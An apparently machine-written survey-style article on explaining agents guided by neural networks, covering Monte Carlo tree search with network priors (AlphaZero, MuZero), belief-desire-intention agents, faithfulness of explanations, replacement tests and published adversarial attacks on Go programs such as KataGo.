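# Explaining agents that are guided by neural networks

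## What is an explainable agent, and what does a neural network add to it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, acting, and observing the result. Chess programs, delivery robots and self-driving cars are all agents. An explainable agent can tell people why it made its choices, such as why it played a move, took a route or braked. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) traces the wish for such explanations to the expert systems of the mid-1970s, which gave advice by applying hand-written rules. The builders of these systems explained a piece of advice by showing the user which rules had led to it.

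Rule tracing works because people wrote every step. Many of the strongest agents since the mid-2010s are only partly written by people. They still decide by an explicit procedure, such as searching through possible futures or picking a stored plan for a goal, but some of the procedure's inputs come from a deep neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on data and which nobody can read line by line. We call such a system a hybrid agent and the network inside it the guiding network. The network often makes the agent much better at its job, but it also makes part of the reason for each choice hard for people to inspect. This raises the question of how much people can still learn from an explanation.

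### States, actions, rewards, values

*Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes a small wheeled robot built to carry mail around a campus. It follows lines on the floor, navigates with QR codes and looks for a charging station when its battery runs low. The state is the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot is, what mail it carries and how full its battery is. An action is anything it can do next, such as turning left or docking to charge. A reward is a number that scores what just happened. For example, the designers might set +10 for a delivered letter, −8 for the time lost in a charging stop and −50 for running flat in a corridor. The agent chooses using its policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, guided by the rewards.

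Value is subtle because it depends on future rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard definitions. The return is the reward added up over time. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the robot is at a junction with one letter and a 30% chance of running flat if it delivers straight away. Delivering now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. Charging first earns −8 and the delivery then earns 10, for a total of 2. The robot should therefore dock, even though docking itself earns a negative reward.

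### Explaining a sequence

Much of the research on explaining AI developed around classifiers, systems that put a label on an input. A classifier handles each photograph separately, so an explanation can be limited to the features of that photograph. The mail robot, by contrast, is at this junction only because of the turn it took a minute ago. Dazeley and colleagues consider this the main difference. Each action helps to bring about the next state, so an explanation can follow a chain of causes backwards or forwards in time. "It docked because it would probably have run flat on the way to the chemistry building" is one such explanation, and a list of the important pixels in the current camera image would not contain it. Agents also differ from classifiers in that they may switch between goals, and a bystander cannot tell which goal an agent is pursuing, whereas a classifier's purpose is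 already known.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in from the left. The car brakes hard and stops, though it could have slowed gently, or held its speed and expected the other driver to yield. A method that highlights the relevant part of the input would presumably highlight the other vehicle. That would be accurate but nearly useless, because the vehicle matters to all three options. *Explainable Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) makes the same criticism of a chess tutor that tells its student only that the upper left corner of the board mattered most. It also criticizes the opposite extreme, a tutor that answers a question about one move by explaining how it plays chess in general.

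The passenger or the student usually wants a comparison. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. The thing that happened is the fact, the alternative is the foil, and a contrastive explanation cites the difference between them. In Miller's example, a woman called Elizabeth opens a door. That she was hot is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Contrastive explanations can be much shorter than complete ones because they can leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common. However, people often don't state the foil, so the explainer has to guess it.

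A short, relevant answer can also be false about the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. They imagine a language system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations than without them, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but none of the explanations would reflect the system's reasoning. So researchers cannot establish faithfulness by showing that users perform well with an explanation or by asking them whether it seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information, and they want researchers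 to measure how faithful each one is. They also refuse to accept without evidence that a method is "inherently interpretable", which matters here because people tend to make that claim about search trees and plans.

### The search agent

As Plaat (2026) describes in *Learning to Play*, programs for chess and similar games have long combined a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores each position. Alan Turing proposed this arrangement in 1952, and Deep Blue used it to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The classic search, minimax, tries every move. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, which is too many for that approach. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which brought a breakthrough in Go in 2006, samples only some of the possibilities.

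Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree whose root is the current situation. Each branch is an action, and each further node is the situation that follows. The program repeats a cycle of four phases, usually called selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation, as in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022).

1. Starting from the root, the program walks down the existing tree and at each node selects the branch that most deserves another look.
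2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new node.
3. From there it plays a rollout: a simulated continuation, with moves more or less at random, until the game ends and somebody has won.
4. It carries the result back up the path it came down, adding one visit to every node on the way and updating each node's average result.

A common rule for "most deserves" in the first phase is UCB1, which picks the action with the highest w/n + C√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of visits to the action so far, w is the number of those that ended in a win, N is the number of visits to the situation in which the action is taken, and C is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that have been tried less often. If, after 100 simulations, a knight move has 36 wins from 60 visits, a bishop move 15 from 30 and a pawn move 4 from 10, then with C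 at 1.4 their scores are 0.99, 1.05 and 1.35. The next simulation therefore tries the pawn move, which has the lowest win rate but also the fewest visits.

In the Go set-up of *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), the program typically runs 5,000 such cycles before each move and then plays the move with the most visits. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) lists other conventions, such as playing the move with the highest win rate, or searching until one move has both the most visits and the highest win rate. If the program in the example stopped now, it would play the knight move, and a person could find a reason in the tree. The knight move received 60 of the 100 simulations, 60% of those ended in a win, and the replies the search examined most form the principal variation, which is its estimate of the best line of play for both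 sides.

### The agent with beliefs, goals and plans

The BDI agent (for beliefs, desires and intentions) comes from a different tradition. It is modelled on the everyday way of explaining people's actions by what they want and how they think they can get it. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the agent's cycle. A revision step turns sensor readings into beliefs, which are stored statements about the world that may be incomplete or wrong, and checks them against the agent's existing beliefs. From its beliefs and current commitments, the agent generates desires, the goals it might pursue, and filters out those that look unachievable. The remaining desires become its intentions, and it carries out a plan for each.

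In most BDI systems, programmers write the agent's library of plans beforehand. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a plan as having a trigger, typically a new goal or belief; a guard, the conditions that must hold before the agent may use the plan; and a body, the things to do. For the mail robot, the trigger might be a new goal to deliver a letter to room 12, and the guard might be a belief that the battery is above 30%. The body might be to follow the line to the second QR code, turn left, and stop at the door. If the guard fails, another plan with the same trigger may apply, such as one that begins at the charging station.

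This design can produce explanations with little extra work. The agent already records its beliefs and goals in symbols that people chose, so an explanation program only has to pick out the ones worth mentioning, though picking well is a problem of its own. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two basic forms of explanation with a boy who opens a window. One cites a belief, that someone was outside, and the other cites a goal, to see who it was.

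### Where the network comes in

A neural network can take over several of these jobs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is the historical example for two of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single network, which takes in a board position s and outputs two things, written (**p**, v) = f(s). The number v is a value estimate, the result to expect from this position. It replaces the rollout, so AlphaZero runs the network once where plain MCTS would play the game out. The list **p** holds the action proposals, a weight for every move before any search. In the formula that combines **p** and v during the search, these weights are called priors, and they steer the search towards some moves and away from others.

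The 2016 version of Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero played against, scored a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. Anyone could print that sum, though a deep search then turned it into a final evaluation. AlphaZero replaced these features with a network that started from random settings and learned from games against itself. Training moved v closer to the actual result of each game and **p** closer to the moves that the search had favoured. This training doesn't require v or **p** to depend on anything a chess player could name.

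The gain was large. In 100 games against Stockfish, at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues credit the network with concentrating the search on promising lines. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. It also tests both of the network's outputs together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the result shows why few people would give up the network to get back a readable sum.

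A network can also predict the next state. Search requires a prediction of what each action leads to. In chess the rules supply this, but no one has written such rules for a crowded corridor. Baier and Kaisers note that in some search agents a network represents the environment itself. This lets the agent plan where no one has written a simulator. It also makes the agent's plans harder to explain, because even the future states in the search tree are now the network's predictions, and some may be impossible.

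BDI agents often use a neural network to turn sensor data into beliefs. A camera image is a grid of numbers, but a guard needs a statement like "the door is open", and networks are better at making that conversion than rules written by programmers. Agiollo and Omicini found little work on this in agent systems. Only eight of the 98 papers they surveyed dealt with sensing, and they describe the benefit without giving a measured improvement. They worry that networks can be unreliable or overconfident. Once the agent has stored "the door is open" as a belief, it treats that belief like any other, and an explanation that cites it will sound just as certain.

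### Why the action is good, and why the agent chose it

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want a justification, which gives the reasons the action is good given how the world is, or a causal account of what inside the agent produced the choice. Miller makes much the same distinction, noting that a justification need not describe the actual decision process. Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the ministers may have passed it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. In that case, the reduction in obesity would justify the tax but wouldn't explain why the government passed it.

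Software can mislead in the same way. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) credits William Swartout's XPLAIN of 1983 as one of the first systems to separate explanation from justification. It mentions the argument from authority as a justification that may persuade users without explaining how the system works. For example, users might be told to follow a program's advice because the best physicians in the country contributed to it.

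Suppose the mail robot now has a search procedure and a network that guides it by estimating, from the camera image, how well each route will go. During training, the north corridor was usually empty and had a blue carpet, and the network's estimates came to depend on the carpet. One day a lecture has just ended and the south corridor is full of students. The robot goes north and arrives on time. North was a good route because it was empty, but the robot chose it because the blue carpet in the image raised the value estimate to 0.9, against 0.6 for the south. The students had no effect on the choice. If the south corridor had the same carpet, the robot would drive into the crowd.

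If the agent had used rollouts in a simulator that included the lecture timetable, the two answers would have agreed, because the simulated delays would have lowered the southern route's score. An agent without a network can also be right for a bad reason. A BDI robot might go north because it falsely believes that the south corridor is locked, but that belief is recorded in words, so a person who asks will find it. The network gives only a score of 0.9, with no reason for it. The justification is enough for someone deciding whether to accept today's route, but someone deciding whether to use the robot in another building needs the causal account.

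The best-known example of a good move that no one could explain at first is from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators and turned the game in its favour. Dazeley and colleagues write that David Silver, who worked on the program, reportedly had no insight into why it had made the move until he went through its calculations.

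### The tree was already a black box

Baier and Kaisers argue that search agents were hard to understand even before neural networks were added to them. People call small decision trees interpretable because they are small, but a search tree is a graph of actions, states and rewards with thousands of nodes, each carrying statistics that change as the search goes on. Its own designers struggle to debug it, and a chess student or the supervisor of a rescue robot in a half-collapsed building could not follow it in real time. Baier and Kaisers therefore treat the search tree as a second black box alongside the neural network, one that researchers had neglected, and they call for work on "explainable search". Theirs is a position paper, with invented examples and no experiment, but a simple calculation supports their argument. At 5,000 simulations a move, a person who needed only a second for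 each would take well over an hour to follow a single move.

Still, the search tree and the network are hard to understand for different reasons. Each node in the tree stands for a move and the position after it, which a chess player would recognise. The difficulty is the number of nodes, and a program can filter and summarise them. This doesn't work for a network, because a single weight usually stands for nothing anyone can name, and leaving out most of the weights does not make the rest readable.

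Besides being large, the search tree may barely contain the move a user asks about. Baier and Kaisers imagine a student who asks why the tutor suggests such a timid move when there is a queen to capture. The capture loses so obviously that the search, guided by good chess knowledge, spent almost no time on it, so the student's foil is hardly in the tree. They propose running a new search that is forced to examine the capture and show the student what goes wrong. This explains well why the suggested move is better, but not why the program chose it, since the new search took place after the choice. The program passed over the capture because its chess knowledge steered the search away from it in advance. In a hybrid agent, the network's prior does this steering.

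## What does the network change in the explanation of a search agent?

The prior steers the search through a single formula. At every node of the tree, AlphaZero selects the action a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value returned by simulations through action a, and P(a) is the action's prior. As in UCB1, n(a) is the number of visits to the action, N is the total number of visits to all actions at that node, and c is a constant that the designers set. The second term is again a bonus for less-visited actions, but it is multiplied by the prior, so an action with a prior of 0.9 gets nine times the bonus of an equally visited action with a prior of 0.1. UCB1 gives an untried action an infinite bonus, so its search tries every action at least once. The 1 in AlphaZero's denominator keeps the bonus finite, so its search can leave some actions untried.

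The network also changes where Q comes from. AlphaZero uses value estimates in place of rollouts, so Q(a) is an average of the network's estimates for positions further down the tree, except where the game has ended and the rules give the result. The program then chooses its move by visit counts, either taking the most visited move or drawing one at random in proportion to the visits, as Silver and colleagues describe.

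This design is also used outside games. *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023) reviews 129 such applications of network-guided MCTS. A network guided the selection of actions in about 62% of them, and AlphaZero's formula was the most common of the 18 versions listed.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent has to choose between actions A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1, but the value estimates are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. Let c be 1.25. For simplicity, assume that the values stay constant during the search, and ignore the 1 in the denominator. Each visit to an action lowers its score, so the two scores stay nearly equal, and this determines how the visits divide. After 100 simulations, A has 75 visits and a score of 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 10/75 = 0.65, and B has 25 visits and a score of 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 10/25 = 0.65.

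| Simulations | Priors of A and B | Visits to A | Visits to B | Action played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 75 | 25 | A |
| 400 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 200 | 200 | tie |
| 1,600 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 431 | 1,169 | B |
| 100 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 32 | 68 | B |

At 100 simulations the agent plays A even though its value estimate for B is higher. It plays A instead of B because the network gave A a prior nine times as high, and the search stopped before the higher estimate for B could outweigh that. With a uniform prior, which gives both actions the same weight, B would have won by 68 visits to 32. Someone who saw only the visit counts would probably miss the prior's role and conclude that the search had looked into both actions and found A better.

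B catches up after (2c(P(A) − P(B)) / (Q(B) − Q(A)))² simulations, which here is 20² = 400. The choice of c therefore matters a lot. Among applications with rewards between −1 and 1, Kemmerling and colleagues found six different values of c, from 0.5 to 5.0. B would catch up after 64 simulations with c at 0.5, and after 6,400 with c at 5.0. A full account of why the agent played A would have to include the value of c, which somebody chose for the whole program long before this decision came up.

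Playing A may still have been right. Training moves the priors towards the actions that earlier searches favoured, so a prior of 0.9 summarises a lot of past searching and could easily be better evidence than 100 new simulations. But nobody can list the past situations behind the 0.9 or check whether they resemble this one in relevant ways.

### What a visit count measures

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the pattern in this example is general. Let y(a) be the share of the visits that goes to action a. AlphaZero's formula drives these shares towards the solution of an optimisation problem:

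maximise Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y).

The sum is the average value the agent would get by choosing actions in these shares. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares are from the prior. It is zero if they match and infinite if an action with a positive prior gets no share. A penalty of this kind is called a regulariser, so MCTS approximately solves a policy optimisation problem that is regularised towards the prior. The weight λ is roughly c/√N once N is much larger than the number of actions, so the prior's pull fades slowly as the search goes on, halving each time the number of simulations quadruples.

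The solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is chosen so that the shares add up to 1. In the example, λ is 0.125 after 100 simulations and α is 0.65. A's share is 0.125 × 0.9 / 0.15 = 0.75 and B's is 0.125 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 0.25, which match the earlier 75 and 25 visits.

Visit counts, the obvious thing to cite when explaining a search, mix the value estimates with the network's prior in proportions that depend on how long the search ran. Saying "the program examined this move most" therefore partly restates what the network proposed before the search began. An honest explanation should give the prior, the value estimate and the visit count separately.

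Grill and colleagues also point out that after the search finds a promising position, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. They built a variant that computes exactly the compromise that the counts approximate, and uses it for searching, acting and training. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 5 simulations per move, the variant did much better than the standard method. From about 24 simulations, the two performed comparably. In a very short search, then, the counts are a poor guide even to that compromise.

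### The action that the search never tried

If we add a third action, C, with a prior of 0.01, its score before its first visit is just its bonus, 1.25 × 0.01 × √N, because AlphaZero starts unvisited actions with Q at 0. The search will not try C until this score exceeds about 0.6, where the scores of A and B are, and that takes roughly 2,300 simulations. With a prior of 0.001, it takes about 230,000. For comparison, MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, used 800 simulations per move in board games.

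After 800 simulations, the tree contains no replies to C and no value for the position after it. If a user asks "Why not C?", the only true answer is that the network gave C a low prior. As with the queen capture that the chess tutor ignored, a new search that examines C could show whether it is a bad action, but not why the agent passed over it.

Some designs exclude actions entirely. In one application that Kemmerling and colleagues describe, the program ranks the actions by the network's probabilities and adds them to the tree in that order until their probabilities sum to 0.995 or it has added 50. The remaining actions never enter that tree, however many simulations the program runs. Designers accept this because it can save a lot of time. Another group in the review reported that guiding the tree's expansion with a network cut computing time by a factor of 20 and gave better solutions.

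A low prior may not be a good reason for the search to pass over an action, because the network may have assigned it without good grounds. Kemmerling and colleagues report an argument by Zombori and co-workers that networks that propose actions tend to be confident even when their predictions are poor, which gives the search a strong, unfounded bias. Zombori's group used a training method that rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Another group in the review made the related criticism that networks trained in a common way concentrate on the best action and don't rank the others by how useful they are. This is a particular problem for explanation because a user's foil is usually one of those other actions.

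### Replacing a part and searching again

The worked example suggests a general test of what a decision depended on. Change one part of the agent, run the search again from the same situation, and see whether it still picks the same action. There are three natural things to change:

- **The prior.** Give every action the same weight.
- **The value estimate.** Use rollouts, another network's estimates, or the same number for every position.
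- **The search budget.** Run many more simulations, or fewer.

In the example with A and B, a uniform prior changes the decision to B. Setting both values to 0.50 leaves the decision at A, which now gets 90 of the 100 visits. Raising the budget to 1,600 changes the decision to B. These three reruns show that A won because of the prior, despite the value estimates, and that it won only because the search was short. This is evidence of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it comes from an experiment on the agent and doesn't depend on anyone finding the answer convincing.

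The tester should run each version many times, because a single changed decision may be due to chance. Baier and Kaisers (2020) note in *Towards Explainable MCTS* that two runs of the same MCTS algorithm on the same problem can build different trees and reach different decisions. The example held the values constant, but in a real search the prior determines which positions the search reaches, and Q is an average over those positions, so replacing the prior throughout the tree also changes Q. To isolate the prior's effect on the first move, the tester has to replace it at the root only.

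A more serious problem is that a part can matter even when replacing it leaves the decision unchanged. For example, the mail robot's network sent it north because of the blue carpet. With timetable-based rollouts in place of the network, the robot would still go north, but to avoid the students. Similarly, if A has both the higher prior and the higher value, either is enough to make the agent choose A. Replacing them one at a time doesn't change the decision, so each looks irrelevant. The tester would have to replace both at once to see that they matter.

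The test can establish that the decision depended on a prior of 0.9, but it cannot explain why the network produced that value.

### No endings to count

In plain MCTS, each rollout plays a simulated game to its end or to a set horizon, so a program can count events during the game as well as wins. Baier and Kaisers built explanations from such counts for Connect Four and Breakthrough. Their program compares the proportion of simulations in which a given event occurs after the recommended move and after an alternative. In Connect Four the event might be that the opponent completes a certain row of four discs, and in Breakthrough that a certain piece is captured or reaches a goal square. Players already understand these events, and the counts come from the same simulations as the move's win rate.

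A value network cuts the simulations short. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports an average tree depth of about 15 moves for a search of 400 simulations in experiments with 9×9 Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku. A program could still count the captures within those 15 moves, but the network's prediction for the rest of the game is a single number, with no record of who wins the corner or which group dies.

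A developer could add rollouts just for the explanation, but the events in them would have played no part in the decision, so they could only help to justify it. Random rollouts were never very good evidence about how strong players would continue, but they were useful for explanation because the program actually used them to choose its move.

Some hybrid agents still use rollouts. Kemmerling and colleagues found 54 applications that evaluate positions with a value network and 26 that run rollouts with a network choosing the moves. One group used a value network near the root and random rollouts deeper in the tree, where the remaining game is short and a rollout can take less time than running the network. An explanation of that agent can still count how its rollouts ended.

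### Values without reasons

Suppose a user asks why B has a value of 0.60. The program can trace the number down the tree. It might show that the average combines a reply that leads to positions worth 0.9 with another that leads to positions worth 0.3. This is useful because it identifies the reply to worry about. But if the user then asks why the position at the end of the branch is worth 0.9, the program has nothing further to trace. The 2016 version of Stockfish could have explained the value using its weighted list of features, but the network outputs only a single number.

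If move B wins because it forces checkmate in four moves, the search tree contains the whole reason. But if B wins because it leads to a slightly more comfortable position 30 moves before the end of the game, the tree contains only a sequence of sensible moves followed by a number from the network. Explanations from the tree are therefore likely to be best for short tactical lines and worst for long-term judgement, where a student would need the most help. A better summary of the tree cannot fix this, because the tree doesn't contain the reasons behind the network's number.

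### When the network also predicts the future

AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so every node in its tree is a real position that a program can draw on a board. MuZero searches without the rules, and its search runs entirely on hidden states, which are large arrays of numbers. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) splits MuZero's network into three functions. The first turns the current board or screen into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and produces a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and produces the priors and the value estimate.

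Training adjusts all three functions together to predict rewards, values and the search's choice of actions. It does not require a hidden state to match the true state of the game, or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that the model need not reconstruct what the agent observes. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model does not have to represent irrelevant detail, and MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. But it complicates explanation, because a node in the tree may not correspond to any situation that anyone could describe.

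To see what the nodes contain, Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari video games, together with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a board or a screen. In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate for the first few predicted moves but blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse. Small moving objects blurred or vanished, and in Breakout, a game about hitting a ball with a paddle, the decoder could not recover the ball.

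One of their Gomoku trees contained impossible futures. In one branch, a player put a stone on an occupied point. In another, the game continued after Black had won, and White also completed a row of five. Even so, the value estimates still favoured Black in that second branch, and in a test over 500 games they remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. An impossible node can therefore have a sensible value estimate that contributes to a good decision. This makes the search hard to explain, because leaving the node out misreports what the search did, while including it gives the user an illegal move as a reason.

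These pictures may also make MuZero's hidden states look more informative than they normally are. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly with the rest of the model, which pushed the hidden states to keep the information needed to redraw the board. An ordinary MuZero is not trained this way, so the decoded boards do not establish what its hidden states contain. Playing strength stayed roughly the same with the decoder, which suggests that developers could build in this much readability with little loss of playing strength.

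He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. They trained agents on Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and compared the model's predicted rewards with those the real environment gave for the same actions. The errors grew with the number of steps predicted and were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take, presumably because these were rare in its training data.

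They then ran a version of the replacement test, comparing scores over whole games rather than single decisions. In every comparison, they replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. They compared MuZero's own prior with a uniform one, and its learned model with the true environment. With the learned model and a uniform prior, the search worked to some degree in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. MuZero's own prior helped a great deal, and He and colleagues think this is partly because it keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

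If the search neglected the foil in a question such as "Why not C?", the usual remedy is to run a new search that forces C. This remedy is weaker when the agent relies on a learned model. AlphaZero's new search can follow the real rules, but MuZero's has to use the learned model. Because the agent rarely takes C, the model's predictions about it are probably among its worst, and the explanation may report a disaster that would never occur.

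The model's quality depends heavily on the task. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's learned model supported search as well as AlphaZero's perfect one, even with 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as much as in training. Guei and colleagues also found that play in Go and Gomoku kept improving with more simulations, while play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got worse after some thousands of simulations. They attribute MuZero's robustness to averaging. Individual value estimates deep in the tree were often wrong, but in Go some were too high and others too low, so the average over a branch was much more accurate than a single estimate.

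### When the search repeats the network's error

Averaging the network's evaluations helps only if their errors differ from position to position. If the network overrates every position in a branch by 0.3, the average is too high by 0.3 whether the search visits a hundred positions or ten million. Something similar has happened in Go.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines MCTS with a network as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, and the adversary could consult KataGo's network during training. The adversary plays bad Go, and human amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning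 at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won most games. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games against a million visits and 72% of 50 against ten million, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes an agent more robust but is not a practical defence by itself.

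An explanation given in the middle of one of these games could have cited millions of simulations, a principal variation and a 99% chance of winning. It would have faithfully reported how KataGo chose its move, but it would also have reassured the user just before KataGo lost. The replacement test might not have helped either, because if the agent still plays the losing move with a thousand times the search budget, the decision looks solid. Stability under more search is evidence only that the search didn't stop too early.

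These positions are rare in ordinary games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. So the result does not mean KataGo's estimates are usually unreliable. But people can learn to exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help.

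In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun to include ring positions in its training, which worked well against the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary still beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one, at the same number of visits. They also tried a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and they replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. That program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. Each defence made attacks harder to find, and defending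 against any one fixed attack took few resources, but none of the defended programs withstood a new attacker.

Other programs share the weakness. Without any further training, the original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and human players have used the ring attack against several more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the network only plays opponents with the same weaknesses. Swapping in another program's value estimates to check a decision can therefore miss a mistake, since two networks trained in the same way can share the flaw that led to it.

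## How can a network-guided search tree be made readable?

A search tree with thousands of nodes is too large to read, so a program has to choose which parts to show and how to describe the rest. Baier and Kaisers argue that explaining an MCTS decision reduces to these two operations. Tree simplification keeps the few future positions and moves that are relevant to the user's question. Subtree summarisation describes everything beneath each remaining node in terms the user already understands. The simplest contrastive explanation keeps only the current position, the position after the recommended move and the position after the move the user had in mind. The summaries must then cover the hundreds of simulated futures that may lie beneath each of those moves.

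Developers could instead build a search small enough to read in full, such as one for chess that looks two moves ahead and only counts pieces. Baier and Kaisers mention this option but prefer to keep the search at full strength and explain it with separate tools.

### Six commands

The tools are six commands implemented for Connect Four and Breakthrough. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid, and the first to line up four wins. Suppose the program recommends d3 (column d, third row) and a student would have played b2.

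The command *explain decision* first shows the principal variation and the main alternatives at each step, using confidence intervals to separate alternatives that could be just as good from those that are clearly worse. It then lists the lines of four that each player is most likely to complete, colours each square by how strongly holding it correlates with winning, and compares d3 with all other moves combined. *Why not b2* compares only two moves, so it can give more detail about each. *Explore* lets the student walk through the finished tree and ask for either explanation at any position. Positions near the leaves have only a few simulations behind them, so the student also learns where the program's evaluations have little support.

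The remaining commands can change the decision. *Think about b2* runs extra simulations on b2, in case its first few results were poor by chance, and reports whether the recommendation changes. *Expect response* lets the student specify how the opponent would answer a move, then repeats the search on that assumption. *Search together* also repeats the search, but pauses when a future position has received a set number of visits and prompts the student to say what should happen there. If the student has a strong intuition, the program treats it as a fixed constraint.

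The summaries in these answers come from counting events in the simulations. Say 200 simulations went through b2, and the opponent completed the diagonal c2–d3–e4–f5 in 56 of them. After d3 the opponent can never complete that diagonal, because the disc on d3 blocks it. So the program can answer that b2 leaves open a diagonal that the opponent completes in 28% of simulations.

A value network removes most of this evidence. If the opponent needs another dozen moves to complete the diagonal, perhaps only 3 of the 200 simulations get that far. The program can still report values of 0.41 for b2 and 0.58 for d3. The diagonal may be the reason for the difference, but nothing in the tree shows that it is.

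| Command | What still works with a value network | What needs extra rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Explain decision | The expected line, the alternatives and their values | Likely lines of four, the coloured board, the comparison of events |
| Why not | Both expected lines and their values, if the search visited the foil enough | The comparison of events after each move |
| Explore | Walking through the tree | Event summaries at each position |
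| Think about, expect response, search together | The new search and its recommendation | The comparison of events in the answer |

Summaries that count something over the next few moves also still work, because a network-guided tree usually reaches that far. One example is the expected balance of pieces in Breakthrough.

Confidence intervals are less informative when a value network replaces rollouts. With rollouts, the interval reflects random variation among the simulated games, and more simulations narrow it around the true average. A value network normally gives the same number for the same position. If it overrates all the positions after d3, the interval can be very narrow and still miss the true value.

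*Think about b2* also has a weakness, because it makes the search examine b2 but still uses the prior to guide the moves that follow. If the network gives a low prior to the one follow-up that makes b2 good, most of the extra simulations will miss it. *Search together* has a similar problem, because it prompts the user for help at positions with many visits, and these are partly the positions that the network proposed. A Go player who knows that KataGo has trouble with rings might do better with *expect response*, where the user chooses the reply to examine.

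### How widely the search spread

Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, summarise AlphaZero-type trees without using rollouts at all. They treat each action's share of the visits as a probability and compute the entropy of every node, a standard measure of how evenly probabilities are spread:

H(node) = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) · H(child a).

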